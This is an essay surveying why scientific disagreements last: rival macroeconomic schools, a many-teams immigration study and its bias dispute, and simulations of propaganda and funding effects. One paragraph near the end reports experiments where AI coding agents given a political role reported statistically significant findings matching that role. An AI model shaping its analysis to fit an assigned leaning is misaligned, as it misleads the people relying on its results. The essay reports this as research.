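If output falls by 3% while the amount of labour and machinery in use falls by 1%, productivity has fallen by about 2%. Real business cycle theory treats such a fall as a technology shock. Work pays less while productivity is low, so people choose to work less, and output falls further. In the simplest version of the theory, a recession is everyone's best response to bad conditions, and a government that tries to prevent it will only do harm.

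The weak point of this calculation is the remainder, because it also reflects how fully firms use their inputs. If a restaurant loses half its customers but keeps all its cooks, its measured productivity halves, even though the cooks are as skilled as before. The growth economist Paul Romer makes this objection in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), writing that the calculation is very sensitive to errors in measuring how fully firms use their inputs. A saltwater economist can therefore interpret the same fall in productivity as a result of weak demand.

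### Calibration and statistical tests

Kydland and Prescott used a method called calibration in place of the usual statistical tests. *The Computational Experiment* (Kydland and Prescott, 1994) describes how it works. The economist takes a model from established theory and uses outside evidence to set its numbers, such as the share of national income that goes to workers or the share of their time people spend at work. The economist then simulates technology shocks of realistic size on a computer and compares the model economy's ups and downs with those of the real economy.

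In the 1982 model, technology shocks alone produced 55% of the variance in American output. The figure rose to nearly 70% if past leisure affected how much people wanted to work now. In another economist's version, where firms could change the number of workers but not their hours, the model economy fluctuated as much as the real one. A later model by Kydland and Prescott gave 90%, or 70% if it cost something to move people in and out of work. They settled on about 70%, but the estimates varied widely with assumptions about the labour market.

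They chose not to use the version that fitted the data best. They argued that every model is false in some respect, so a statistical test will reject any of them given enough data. In their view, a model should be judged by whether it answers the question it was built for. They also declined to defend the method at length, because such debates "generally serve to define schools rather than to produce agreement".

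In Kydland and Prescott's model, productivity and hours of work almost always rose and fell together, while in the United States the correlation was about zero. Critics considered this a failure. Kydland and Prescott replied that the mismatch made them more confident, because other kinds of shock should push hours and productivity in opposite directions. If technology explained only 70% of fluctuations, the two effects could cancel out. They conceded that the mismatch would have been serious if technology had explained nearly all fluctuations. Their reply is logically sound, but it relies on shocks that their model left out and leaves critics few ways to show from the data that the model is wrong.

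Formal statistical tests rarely changed anyone's mind. Summers discusses a prizewinning 1982 study in which Lars Hansen and Kenneth Singleton tested a model of how consumers' choices affect the returns on investments. The model failed, but the result didn't show which of its many assumptions was wrong, and Summers could find no new theory that came from the study. He thought that economists had learned far more from well-chosen historical episodes, and that Friedman and Anna Schwartz's history of American money had done more than any formal test to persuade the profession that money matters.

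Summers did not think economists' disagreements over methods followed the division between the schools. He criticised Keynesians who relied on formal tests and praised a calibration exercise co-written by Prescott. Still, because methods varied, no single result could count against both schools. A freshwater economist could cite a model that reproduced most of the business cycle, a saltwater economist could cite recessions that followed tight money, and each could dismiss the other's evidence as the wrong kind. Summers suspected that economists could find some model of rational behaviour to justify any policy.

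### The recession that didn't happen

Even economists who agree on a method have trouble measuring the multiplier, the amount by which output rises for each extra dollar of government spending. Suppose output falls by 3% in a recession despite a stimulus worth 2% of output. The multiplier is the fall that the stimulus prevented, divided by the size of the stimulus:

If output would otherwise have fallen by 4.2%: (4.2 − 3) / 2 = 0.6

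If output would otherwise have fallen by 6%: (6 − 3) / 2 = 1.5

A multiplier of 0.6 means that public spending partly displaced private spending, while 1.5 means that it encouraged more private spending. The government's accounts and the output figures are identical either way, and nobody observes what would have happened without the stimulus. Economists have to estimate this with a model that already contains assumptions about how well stimulus works.

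In 2009, Barack Obama's advisers forecast that US unemployment would peak at about 8% with a stimulus and 9% without one. Congress passed the stimulus, and unemployment reached 10%. Opponents concluded that the stimulus had failed, while supporters concluded that the recession was worse than anyone had known, and the forecast could not be used to settle which side was right.

Bigger models make this kind of underdetermination worse. Romer considers a simplified model with seven variables, such as output, wages and inflation, each of which can affect all the others. It has 49 unknown numbers, but the average values of the variables supply only seven equations, so 42 of the numbers must come from elsewhere. If people's expectations of each variable also matter, the shortfall grows to 91. Economists often fill it with "priors", or initial guesses that the data can revise. Romer cites work showing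 that different priors led to different results in one influential model. A reader who sees only the final estimate may think it came from the data.

### Convergence, and the split after 2008

By the mid-2000s the schools seemed to be merging. New Keynesian models took rational expectations and individual decision-making from the freshwater school, and slow-moving prices and a role for policy from the saltwater school. Olivier Blanchard wrote in August 2008 that macroeconomists had come to share much of their vision of the field, and Michael Woodford described a similar convergence in 2009. But as Conversable Economist explains, economists could still disagree, and the shared model gave them a common framework for arguing about whether particular numbers were high or low.

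The financial crisis that became acute in September 2008 ended the truce. The standard models did little to explain it, and governments had to decide quickly whether to borrow and spend. Paul Krugman, a saltwater economist and newspaper columnist, wrote in 2009 that his profession had mistaken elegant mathematics for truth. John Cochrane of Chicago answered that Krugman was dismissing decades of research and attacking people instead of arguments. Lucas had already called the case for Obama's stimulus "schlock economics". According to Slate's *Freshwater Macroeconomics Has Failed the Market Test* (2013), freshwater economists seemed to need to believe that their opponents were frauds as well as mistaken. Krugman's article shows contempt for freshwater economists too.

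Slate also reports that Stephen Williamson, a freshwater economist, thought macroeconomics stays divided because there is no money at stake. In his view, people on Wall Street reward good financial economics because they want to make money, whereas politicians reward anyone who supports their programme. If he is right, a commercial stake can help end a dispute when the people who hold it profit from the truth rather than from one particular answer. That seems plausible for traders, but finance has its own long disputes. Summers noted in 1991 that a large literature on whether share prices fluctuate too much had changed almost nobody's mind.

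The schools have since drawn closer again without merging. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from James Tobin* (2023) describes them as intertwined in New Keynesian economics, though saltwater economists still accuse their rivals of assuming that people are more rational, and markets closer to perfect, than they really are.

### Romer's charge of loyalty

Romer blamed the trouble on loyalty. In 2015 he complained of "mathiness", his word for mathematics that disguises academic politics as science. In a 2016 paper he accused Lucas, Prescott and Thomas Sargent of leading a group that put its leaders above the facts. He wrote that all three had done important work before 1980 and had faced harsh and sometimes unfair attacks for it together. In a blog post quoted by Equitable Growth, he compared the resulting loyalty to that of a platoon in battle, and said the economists no longer challenged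 one another's models.

Romer's main factual example is the early 1980s. Paul Volcker became head of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in August 1979. Its main interest rate, minus inflation, soon rose from about zero to about 5%. Two recessions followed, unemployment reached 10.8%, and inflation fell sharply. Romer thinks no one who looks at this episode can doubt that monetary policy matters, yet Prescott taught his students that it hardly mattered.

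Romer then cites a 2003 lecture in which Lucas endorsed Prescott's estimate that technology shocks caused 84% of the variation in output. The margin of error on that estimate ran from 0% to 100%, and other methods had given estimates from zero to about 80%. Lucas had been much more cautious in the 1990s. Romer says the only explanation he can see is that Lucas was supporting his friend.

Other explanations are possible. Lucas wrote in 2013 that he had been talking about the United States after the Second World War, and that he did think money mattered in the Great Depression and after 2008. He had also been asking how much people would gain from still steadier policy, which could be very little even if bad policy does great damage. This doesn't excuse his confidence in the 84%, but overconfidence is also common among people who aren't protecting a friend. Kydland and Prescott's 1994 paper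 also fits badly with the picture of a group that would admit nothing, since they wrote that economists needed stronger theory before they could say how much monetary shocks contribute to business cycles.

Romer's account of why few economists spoke up is more persuasive. He had left academic life and no longer needed journals or honours, so he had less to lose by criticising the field. Some colleagues who agreed with him in private advised him to keep quiet, and a friend of Lucas told him "you are killing Bob". In a 2006 interview quoted in *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023), the labour economist David Card described losing friends who felt that he had betrayed economics by finding that minimum wages did little harm to employment. He said this was one reason he stopped working on the subject. An identity stake can reduce the evidence on a question even when nobody suppresses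 a result.

According to Black (2016), Lucas and Prescott did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and Sargent said that he had not read the paper but suggested that Romer might be out of touch. Econlib's *Shun the paper* (2015), a reply to Romer's earlier posts, agreed with him about intellectual honesty but asked how large a majority it takes to make something an objective truth, especially in macroeconomics. Kocherlakota (2016), a former president of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, also wanted theory to rest more firmly on evidence. But he held up Lucas, Sargent and Prescott, whom Romer had portrayed as loyal insiders, as the sort of people who could achieve this, because they had taken big risks to change the field in the 1970s.

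Citations partly show how separate the schools are. Dawn (2015) reports that Ali Sina Önder and Marko Terviö found economists were 16% more likely to cite a paper from their own group of universities than one from the other group, with the sharpest division in macroeconomics. The gap is real but small for two supposedly hostile camps, and some of it may exist because economists know their neighbours' work better.

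### Measuring economists' politics

Studies of whether economists' politics affect their conclusions seem to contradict one another. Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl (2013) analysed the answers of 51 economists from seven leading American departments to a panel's policy questions. They found wide agreement and no sign of a split between liberals and conservatives. But according to Javdani and Chang, Tod van Gunten and colleagues reanalysed the same answers in 2016 and found a consistent ideological pattern. Economists who shared a party, department or circle of friends tended to give more similar answers.

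Both results can be true. If 95% of left-leaning economists and 85% of right-leaning ones support a statement, there is a consensus across political lines, yet politics still helps predict who will dissent. Economists can also agree that a tax discourages work but disagree about how much.

Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, matched the membership lists of the American Economic Association to political donations and to petitions economists had signed. Of the 238 economists who had both donated and signed, none gave to one side and signed for the other. The researchers then trained a program to predict these economists' politics from phrases in their academic articles, allowing for the topic, and used it to estimate the politics of economists who had neither donated nor signed.

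Economists whose wording suggested that they were on the left tended to report numbers that favoured government intervention, while those on the right tended to report numbers that favoured free markets. One such number is the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how strongly people's reported income responds when they keep less of each extra dollar. The estimate from the most left-wing authors implies a best top tax rate of 77%, and the one from the most right-wing authors implies 60%. In a common formula the best rate is 1/(1 + 1.5e), where e is the elasticity, so these rates would correspond to elasticities of about 0.20 and 0.44. Two careful economists could easily differ by that much, even though the difference matters a great deal for tax policy.

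Jelveh and colleagues do not claim that politics caused the difference. An economist who keeps finding that taxes do a lot of damage may become more conservative as a result. The economists also chose their own data and methods, unlike the teams in the experiment on immigration and welfare. The estimates concern subjects such as wages, job training, unions and taxes, so they are only indirect evidence about the multiplier.

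Javdani and Chang ran an experiment in which they asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements by prominent economists. To test whether the name attached to a statement affected agreement, they randomly varied whether participants saw it with a mainstream economist's name, a less mainstream name or no name. Agreement was 7.3% lower on average with the less mainstream name than with the mainstream one, and 11.3% lower with no name. Yet 82% of the participants said that people should judge a statement by its content alone.

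Javdani and Chang conclude that economists have both an ideological bias and a bias towards authority, but the averages support the second more clearly. Economists agreed more with statements attributed to a less mainstream name than with unattributed ones, which is odd if they were mainly reacting against unwelcome politics. It may also be reasonable to trust a statement more when a respected expert made it. *Who Said or What Said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, tested this explanation and found no support for it. The names affected experts on a topic about as much as other economists, although experts should rely less on names. The effect also differed a lot with participants' own politics, which is the best evidence of ideology in the study.

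Politics seems to shift economists' estimates and judgments moderately, but not to divide them into two camps. A moderate shift is enough to keep the size of the fiscal multiplier in dispute, because plausible estimates of it fall both above and below 1.

### Better experiments and the inflation of 2021–2023

Some newer evidence addresses the missing comparison by comparing regions within a country. When American military spending rises, some states receive much more of it than others, for reasons that have little to do with their economies at the time. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson used these differences in a 2014 study and found that an extra dollar of military spending raised a state's output by about $1.50 relative to other states. This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest real business cycle models. But all states share one central bank and pay the same federal taxes, so the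 figure isn't the national multiplier. If the whole country gets a stimulus, the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates and offset part of it, so an economist can accept the state estimate of 1.5 and still believe the national multiplier is 0.6.

Economists have also found better ways to isolate the effects of monetary policy. Central banks usually change interest rates in response to the economy, so a simple correlation between rates and output proves little. In 1989, Christina Romer and David Romer therefore searched the Federal Reserve's records for times when officials deliberately accepted weaker output to reduce inflation. Later researchers measured how financial markets moved in the minutes around an announcement, when little other news was likely to arrive. This work has mostly found that tight money reduces output, though by varying amounts, so few economists now defend the 1976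 freshwater doctrine that monetary policy has no real effect.

Both schools could claim the inflation that followed the pandemic as support for their theories. American inflation rose from under 2% at the start of 2021 to about 9% in June 2022, after very large government payments to households. In saltwater theory, too much demand pushes prices up, and Summers warned of this early in 2021. Krugman expected little inflation and later admitted he had been wrong. Freshwater economists would expect a large increase in public debt to raise prices more than output, and Cochrane argued that people spent the money because they saw no plan to repay the debt.

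Inflation then fell to about 3% within a year, while unemployment stayed below 4%. This was awkward for Summers, who had said in 2022 that it might take five years of unemployment above 5% to bring inflation under control. A freshwater economist could explain the fall by saying that people trusted the central bank and adjusted their expectations, while a saltwater economist could say that shortages of fuel and parts had eased. Probably both happened, and national figures for a single episode can't show how much each contributed.

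The episode also weakens Romer's claim that the Volcker years were a nearly decisive experiment. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate by about five percentage points in 2022 and 2023, and this time no recession followed. Money could still matter as much as he says, because inflation in 2022 was so high that interest rates stayed below it for months after the increases began, whereas Volcker pushed them well above it.

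## Many research teams, one dataset: immigration and support for welfare

Economists on the left and right tend to report different numbers, but they also choose different data, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from their politics. The organisers of one social science project came closer to isolating this effect by giving 73 teams of researchers the same data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for government social programmes. Many researchers have an ideological stake in the answer, because if the hypothesis is true, opponents of immigration can argue that it undermines the welfare state.

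### The experiment

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) describe the project in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*. It involved 161 researchers, mostly sociologists and political scientists. Their data came from an international survey that asked people in 31 mostly rich countries whether the government should be responsible for six things, including health care, housing and jobs. The survey ran up to five times in each country between 1985 and 2016, and the organisers added figures on immigration.

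Every team first reproduced a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had mostly found no effect. Each team then designed what it considered the best test of the hypothesis and submitted a plan before running it. Everyone who finished would be a co-author of the final paper, whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

The teams produced 1,253 estimates. About 25% showed a statistically significant fall in support where there was more immigration, 17% showed a significant rise, and the other 58% showed no clear effect. The teams' own conclusions also conflicted. Of 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 said that the data couldn't test it. (The paper gives the 23 as 28.5% of the total, but 23 out of 89 is 26%.)

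The organisers recorded 107 features of the teams and their models that at least three teams shared, such as the countries they included and the statistical method they used. The research design explained only 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and attitudes explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. One reason may be that choices matter mainly in combination. In a later simulation, no single choice explained much of the variation, but combinations explained a good deal of it.

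### One hypothesis or several

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that the teams were testing several different hypotheses. They could choose among six measures of support, at least two measures of immigration, and many sets of countries and years, so he thinks it would have been remarkable if the results had not varied. The hypothesis was worded broadly enough to allow this. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), which adapts the project's task for AI systems, gives a long form of it that covers both a larger stock of foreigners and a larger increase in that stock.

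The choice between stock and flow can reverse a result. Suppose four countries have these invented figures:

| Country | Immigrants' share of the population (stock) | Yearly rise in that share (flow) | People who support social programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.2 points | 72% |
| B | 15% | 0.4 points | 76% |
| C | 10% | 0.6 points | 80% |
| D | 5% | 0.8 points | 84% |

A team that uses the stock finds that support is 4 points lower for every 5 extra points of immigrants. A team that uses the flow finds that support is 4 points higher for every extra 0.2 points of yearly growth. Both calculations are correct, but they have opposite signs because immigration has slowed in the countries with the most immigrants. The first team can say that people react to the immigrants they live among, and the second that people react to change. In the actual project, 16 teams treated stock and flow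 as separate tests and gave a conclusion for each.

Engzell also points out that much of the variation was between estimates by the same team. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) attribute 11.2% of the total variance to differences between teams. They consider this substantial, since teams still drew contradictory conclusions, and they agree that nobody yet knows how much a more precise hypothesis would have helped.

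Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) argue in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that the teams hardly disagreed. On a standardised scale, 90% of the estimates were very close to zero, between −0.037 and 0.037. In their *Reply to Mathur et al.*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) accept that effect sizes deserve more attention, but note that many conclusions still supported the hypothesis despite the small effects. The teams' estimates therefore differed less than their conclusions did.

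*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a review of how much results vary between analysts, left the project out because it isn't obvious which number to use for each team.

### Researchers' views on immigration

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for an explanation in the researchers' own views on immigration. Before analysing any data, the researchers had said whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, fewer than 8% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0.

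They classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had chosen 5 or 6. They classed any other team as anti-immigration if at least one member had chosen 1 or 2, and the rest as moderate. The table gives the unadjusted results. An estimate of −0.019 means support falls by 1.9 percentage points for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. "Large" estimates are those in the lowest or highest tenth of all estimates.

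| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Large, significant negative estimates | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Large, significant positive estimates | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Average referee score | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The groups' averages are close, but the groups differ more in how often they reported large effects. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills, experience and team size, the gap between the averages of pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085, with a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.15.

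Some of the estimates behind these figures are hard to believe. A tenth of them were below −0.071. At −0.071, support for social programmes would fall by about 35 percentage points in a country whose immigrant share rose from 10% to 15%.

Even if the gap of 0.085 is right, politics explains little of the disagreement. The statistical model that produced this figure also includes discipline, skills and experience, and all of these together account for only 7% of the variation in the estimates.

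Borjas and Breznau trace most of the gap to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge the survey questions into a single measure of support
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow
- whether to use a method that allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include all the available countries
- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these. Borjas and Breznau gave each combination an expected result, the average estimate from all the models that used it. The gap in expected results between the two groups was 0.058, or 68% of the full gap. Measuring the teams' views another way lowers that share to 54%.

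This calculation is partly circular. If only one team used a combination, its expected result is that team's own average, so the combination will seem to explain the result whatever caused it. Borjas and Breznau report that only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. The problem is therefore probably worst where the groups differ most. No single choice separated the groups sharply. According to the paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2026), anti-immigration teams used the stock in 58% of their models and pro-immigration teams in 50%.

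The referee scores come from the researchers, who rated written descriptions of other teams' models before seeing one another's results. The moderate teams scored highest and the pro-immigration teams lowest, although the pro-immigration teams had the most statistical skill and experience with the topic. Referees may have preferred conventional models like the one all the teams had just reproduced, and Borjas and Breznau accept that an unusual model may be closer to the truth.

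An earlier version of *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* said that lower-rated models helped produce the different estimates at the two extremes. If poor models were the main cause, giving higher-rated models more weight should shrink the gap between those estimates. In the published version, that weighting widened the gap slightly, from 0.085 to 0.090.

### The dispute over the result

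Breznau was now contradicting his own 2022 paper, which had found no significant link between researchers' attitudes and their results. Borjas and Breznau explain that the earlier analysis adjusted for the teams' modelling choices. If attitudes affect results through those choices, adjusting for them hides the effect, much as comparing only people with equally damaged lungs would hide the harm that smoking does.

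They are right, but this doesn't fully explain the contradiction. The 2022 paper also reported simple correlations without that adjustment, and those weren't significant either. In the 2026 paper's supplement, the unadjusted gap is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03, so it could easily be chance. The gap becomes clearly significant only after adjustment for the researchers' disciplines.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) criticize that adjustment in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. The adjustment compares teams with others of the same disciplinary make-up, but four teams were alone in their category, so they effectively dropped out of the analysis, along with 80 estimates that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl put them back, the gap was no longer significant.

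Auspurg and Brüderl analyzed the same data as Borjas and Breznau and reached the opposite conclusion about why researchers' results differed. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes their paper at length, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis. Only three gave a significant positive result: Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau had themselves run 883 versions and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a looser threshold than usual. Their versions were combinations of models they had already used, while Auspurg and Brüderl also changed how the outcome was constructed and how much weight each team's estimates received.

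In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and see no reason to correct anything. "Error" is probably too strong for a debatable set of categories. They also have some evidence, since the gap was still significant, at 0.068, when they classified teams only by the lead author's discipline, which should leave fewer teams alone in a category. But even if leaving out four teams was not an error, the result is weak because it can disappear when those teams are put back into the analysis.

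A preprint of the reply, by Breznau and Borjas (2026), adds that Auspurg and Brüderl have rechecked more than ten studies and found every one unreliable, which suggests that the critics may be biased. For comparison, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reports checks on 110 articles in which 72% of the significant estimates remained significant. Ten failures out of ten would be very unlikely if the critics picked studies at random, but people usually recheck studies they already doubt. The critics' record also isn't evidence about whether four teams dropped out of this analysis.

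The blog post goes too far in the other direction when it suggests that the study inadvertently showed no detectable bias. The unadjusted gap of 0.05 is in the direction that Borjas and Breznau expected, and its margin of error includes both zero and gaps larger than 0.085. There are too few teams to tell whether there was bias, especially as only nine were anti-immigration. Borjas and Breznau also suspect that some researchers hid anti-immigration views because they knew the organisers would see their answers.

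### Whether attitudes caused the choices

Nobody assigned the researchers' views at random, so a link between views and results might come from training. Suppose that sociologists favour immigration more than economists do and also learn methods that give lower estimates. Their training would then hide part of the effect of their views, and adjusting for discipline would reveal it. This could justify the adjustment, but Auspurg and Brüderl say that Borjas and Breznau, who made it, never explain why discipline would have this effect.

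Before the analysis, researchers' views on immigration were almost unrelated to whether they thought the hypothesis was true (a correlation of −0.08). Adjusting for this expectation left the gap almost unchanged. If the gap is real, it therefore looks more like motivated reasoning, where researchers favor the result they want, than like researchers confirming what they already believed. Kunda found these two explanations hard to tell apart.

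This assumes that people who favour immigration want to find that it increases support for social programmes. A reader of the blog post objects that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce that support. Most of the researchers were probably not libertarians, but the survey question on immigration laws can't identify those who were.

Experimenters can assign views to AI systems at random. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers told some AI agents to act as scientists who wanted much looser immigration laws. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes a similar experiment with the immigration data. Thirteen of the 18 agents given an anti-immigration role reported significant negative effects, and nine of the 19 given a pro-immigration role reported significant positive ones. No agent running on either of two newer models, Claude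 Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, reported a significant result that matched its role.

The first result confirms that an analyst who leans one way can get an answer that fits that leaning from these data. It is weaker evidence about how human analysts behave, because *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* also told its agents, in the pro-immigration instructions, what the evidence generally suggests and encouraged them to trust their own judgment about which findings were credible.

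### One experiment and a long dispute

The project shows that honest researchers can reach contradictory conclusions from identical data, even when none of them is paid to prefer an answer. A critic who suspects a rival of bias therefore needs more evidence than the rival's result. Teams had to submit a plan in advance, but they still disagreed. Many plans lacked detail, and the organisers kept no record of the models that teams tried and abandoned, so we can't tell whether anyone searched for a result they wanted.

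It is much harder to say whether ideology would keep such a dispute going for decades. The organisers chose the question, supplied most of the data and guaranteed publication, which removed several of the ways a stake usually affects research. The teams also had little opportunity to collect better data, which is how many scientific disputes end. Engzell considers the survey inadequate for a question about cause and effect, a problem that goodwill among the teams could not have fixed.

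After the organisers revealed everyone's results, the teams could change their models and submit new conclusions. None did, although some corrected coding mistakes that the organisers had found. The researchers had little reason to do more work on a paper that already included them, so this is weak evidence of the stubbornness that could make a dispute last. A better test would follow the same people for years as they answered critics and got new data, or have opponents design a study together.

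## Models of how funding and distrust keep scientists divided

Some philosophers of science have simulated scientific communities on a computer, with and without a sponsor, and compared the results, because nobody can rerun a long dispute without its sponsors to see whether it would have ended sooner. Most of these simulations build on a model that the economists Bala and Goyal published in 1998 and the philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted to science in 2007.

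In one model, a group of doctors choose between two treatments. They know that the old one works for 50% of patients. The new one is a little better, but the doctors know only that it is either a little better or a little worse. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence in the new treatment. In each round, those who are more than 50% confident try it on a fixed number of patients, and the rest use the old one, which yields no new information. The doctors share their results and update their confidence with Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a new result should change a belief. If nobody interferes, the group always ends up agreeing, usually on the better treatment.

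### A propagandist who never lies

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) added policy makers and a propagandist to this model. The policy makers do no research, start out doubtful about the new treatment, and hear from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees all the results and shows the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did badly. This sharing is selective, but every result is genuine and the propagandist does not interfere with the scientists. Still, in many of the simulations the scientists became almost certain that the new treatment was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse.

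A small example shows how true reports can do this. Suppose a treatment works for 60% of patients, and an observer is trying to decide whether the figure is 60% or 40%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A study with four successes in ten patients has two more failures than successes, so it multiplies the odds by:

(1/1.5)² = 4/9

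An observer who is 90% confident in the treatment has odds of 9 to 1. If the propagandist sends three such studies, the odds become:

9 × (4/9)³ = 0.79

That is a confidence of about 44%, so the observer now leans towards the wrong answer.

Chance produces plenty of these studies. If a treatment works for 60% of patients, about 17% of ten-patient studies will have four successes or fewer, but under 2% of hundred-patient studies will have fewer than 50. If researchers divide 200 patients into 20 small studies, the propagandist can expect about three misleading ones. If they run two large studies instead, the propagandist has a 97% chance of finding nothing to share. A reader who sees the results for all 200 patients will normally end up almost certain that the treatment works, however the researchers divided them, so running small studies does little harm unless someone shares the results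 selectively.

Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help. In the same example, a typical ten-patient study has two more successes than failures, while a misleading one averages about three more failures than successes. If 20 scientists are testing the treatment, the propagandist gets about three misleading studies per round, and a policy maker has to hear directly from about five scientists to move towards the truth. With 100 scientists, the propagandist gets about 17 misleading studies, and the policy maker has to hear from about 24 scientists. Weatherall and colleagues found that policy makers who listened to a fixed number of scientists often did worse as the community grew. A long debate also helped the propagandist if the misleading studies already outweighed what policy makers heard from scientists.

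A propagandist with money can also run studies and hide the ones with unfavorable results, much as the sponsor of gabapentin held back trials. This works best when each study is as small as possible. By splitting 1,000 patients into one-patient studies, the propagandist could publish only the failures, about 400 of them, and make it look as if the treatment never worked. Real journals wouldn't print one-patient studies. Weatherall and colleagues also think that sharing other people's results is often more effective, since it costs less and is harder to detect.

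Journalists can unintentionally slow policy makers' progress towards the truth by reporting both sides equally. American broadcasting rules required balanced coverage of controversial subjects from 1949 to 1987. In simulations where a journalist reported one result from each side in every round, policy makers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random.

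The policy makers in this model are rather gullible, because they never ask how the propagandist chose the results. Suppose an observer knows that researchers have done 20 ten-patient studies and that the propagandist passes on every unfavourable one. If the treatment worked for only 40% of patients, about 13 of the studies should be unfavourable, so receiving just three would be strong evidence that the treatment works. Real officials rarely know how many studies exist, so they are probably easier to mislead than this observer but harder to mislead than the simulated policy makers.

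### A funder who changes the field

A sponsor can also mislead the scientists themselves through what Holman and Bruner call industrial selection. Their main example is drugs for irregular heartbeats.

In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats could prevent sudden cardiac deaths, though he warned that the drugs might sometimes endanger patients. His group judged a drug by whether patients survived, which took years. The researchers Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged it by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker method. They also organised a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Speakers there argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive".

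The quicker method gradually became standard, even among researchers who took no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner argue that industry money corrupted nobody. Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry, and several researchers with industry funding helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. But when Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. They may not have tried to change his mind, but other researchers could presumably see what had happened to him, which gave them a reason to avoid second thoughts if they wanted to keep their funding. Morganroth's consistency shows that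 he didn't form his opinion because of the money, but the money may still have helped him keep it.

Holman and Bruner's model tests whether selection is enough without that kind of pressure. Its 20 scientists update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, regardless of who funds them. Each has a method that makes a drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. Scientists occasionally leave, and each newcomer learns a method from an existing scientist, most often a productive one. A company pays for extra experiments by anyone whose method makes its drug look better than it is.

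Suppose two scientists each run 75 experiments a round, and the company pays one of them to run 20 more. If a newcomer chooses which of them to learn from in proportion to how many experiments each runs, the chance of choosing the funded one is 95/170, or 56%. With 100 extra experiments, it is 175/250, or 70%. As more newcomers choose this way, the method that favors the company spreads to scientists who have never taken the company's money. In the simulations, communities with such a funder settled on the worse treatment more often.

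Public money could make matters worse. In one version of the model, a public agency funded everyone who ran more than 75 experiments. A scientist who ran 60 alone and 20 more with company funding would qualify, so the agency paid for more of the work the company preferred. The agency did better when it ignored experiments the company had funded.

The model describes a funder that supports many researchers long enough to influence how the next generation works, whereas the sugar industry's Project 226 and the MACH alcohol trial were single projects.

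### Distrust between honest camps

Scientists can also stay divided when no sponsor is involved. Since the early 1990s, doctors have argued about whether the tick-borne bacteria that cause Lyme disease can survive a short course of antibiotics. Most doctors think they don't, and randomised trials support their view that long courses are useless. A minority who treat "chronic Lyme" say long courses help, and cite experiments in which the bacteria survived heavy treatment in monkeys. Each camp can read the other's evidence but discounts it. The majority consider the minority quacks, and the minority think industry has influenced the majority.

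In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) believe that most doctors in the chronic Lyme dispute want to help patients and find out the truth. They offer little evidence for this, and some of the doctors presumably make a living from chronic Lyme. But the paper's model shows that distrust could divide even scientists with no stake in the dispute.

In the model, everyone is honest and sees everyone else's results. The only change from the basic version is that scientists give less weight to results from people who disagree with them, and ignore those results completely if the disagreement is large enough. This rule is somewhat reasonable, because a scientist who thinks a colleague is wrong about the main question has some reason to doubt the colleague's experiments too.

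Suppose a believer who is 60% confident in the new treatment tries it on ten patients, and seven recover. Her confidence rises to 88%. The table shows how two sceptics respond if scientists ignore anyone whose confidence differs from theirs by 50 points or more. The sceptic who is 30% confident comes from O'Connor and Weatherall's example, and the other figures follow from their formula.

| Sceptic's confidence before | After, with full trust | After, with distrust | Gap from the believer, before and after |
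|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 45% | 30 points, then 43 |
| 20% | 56% | 27% | 40 points, then 61 |

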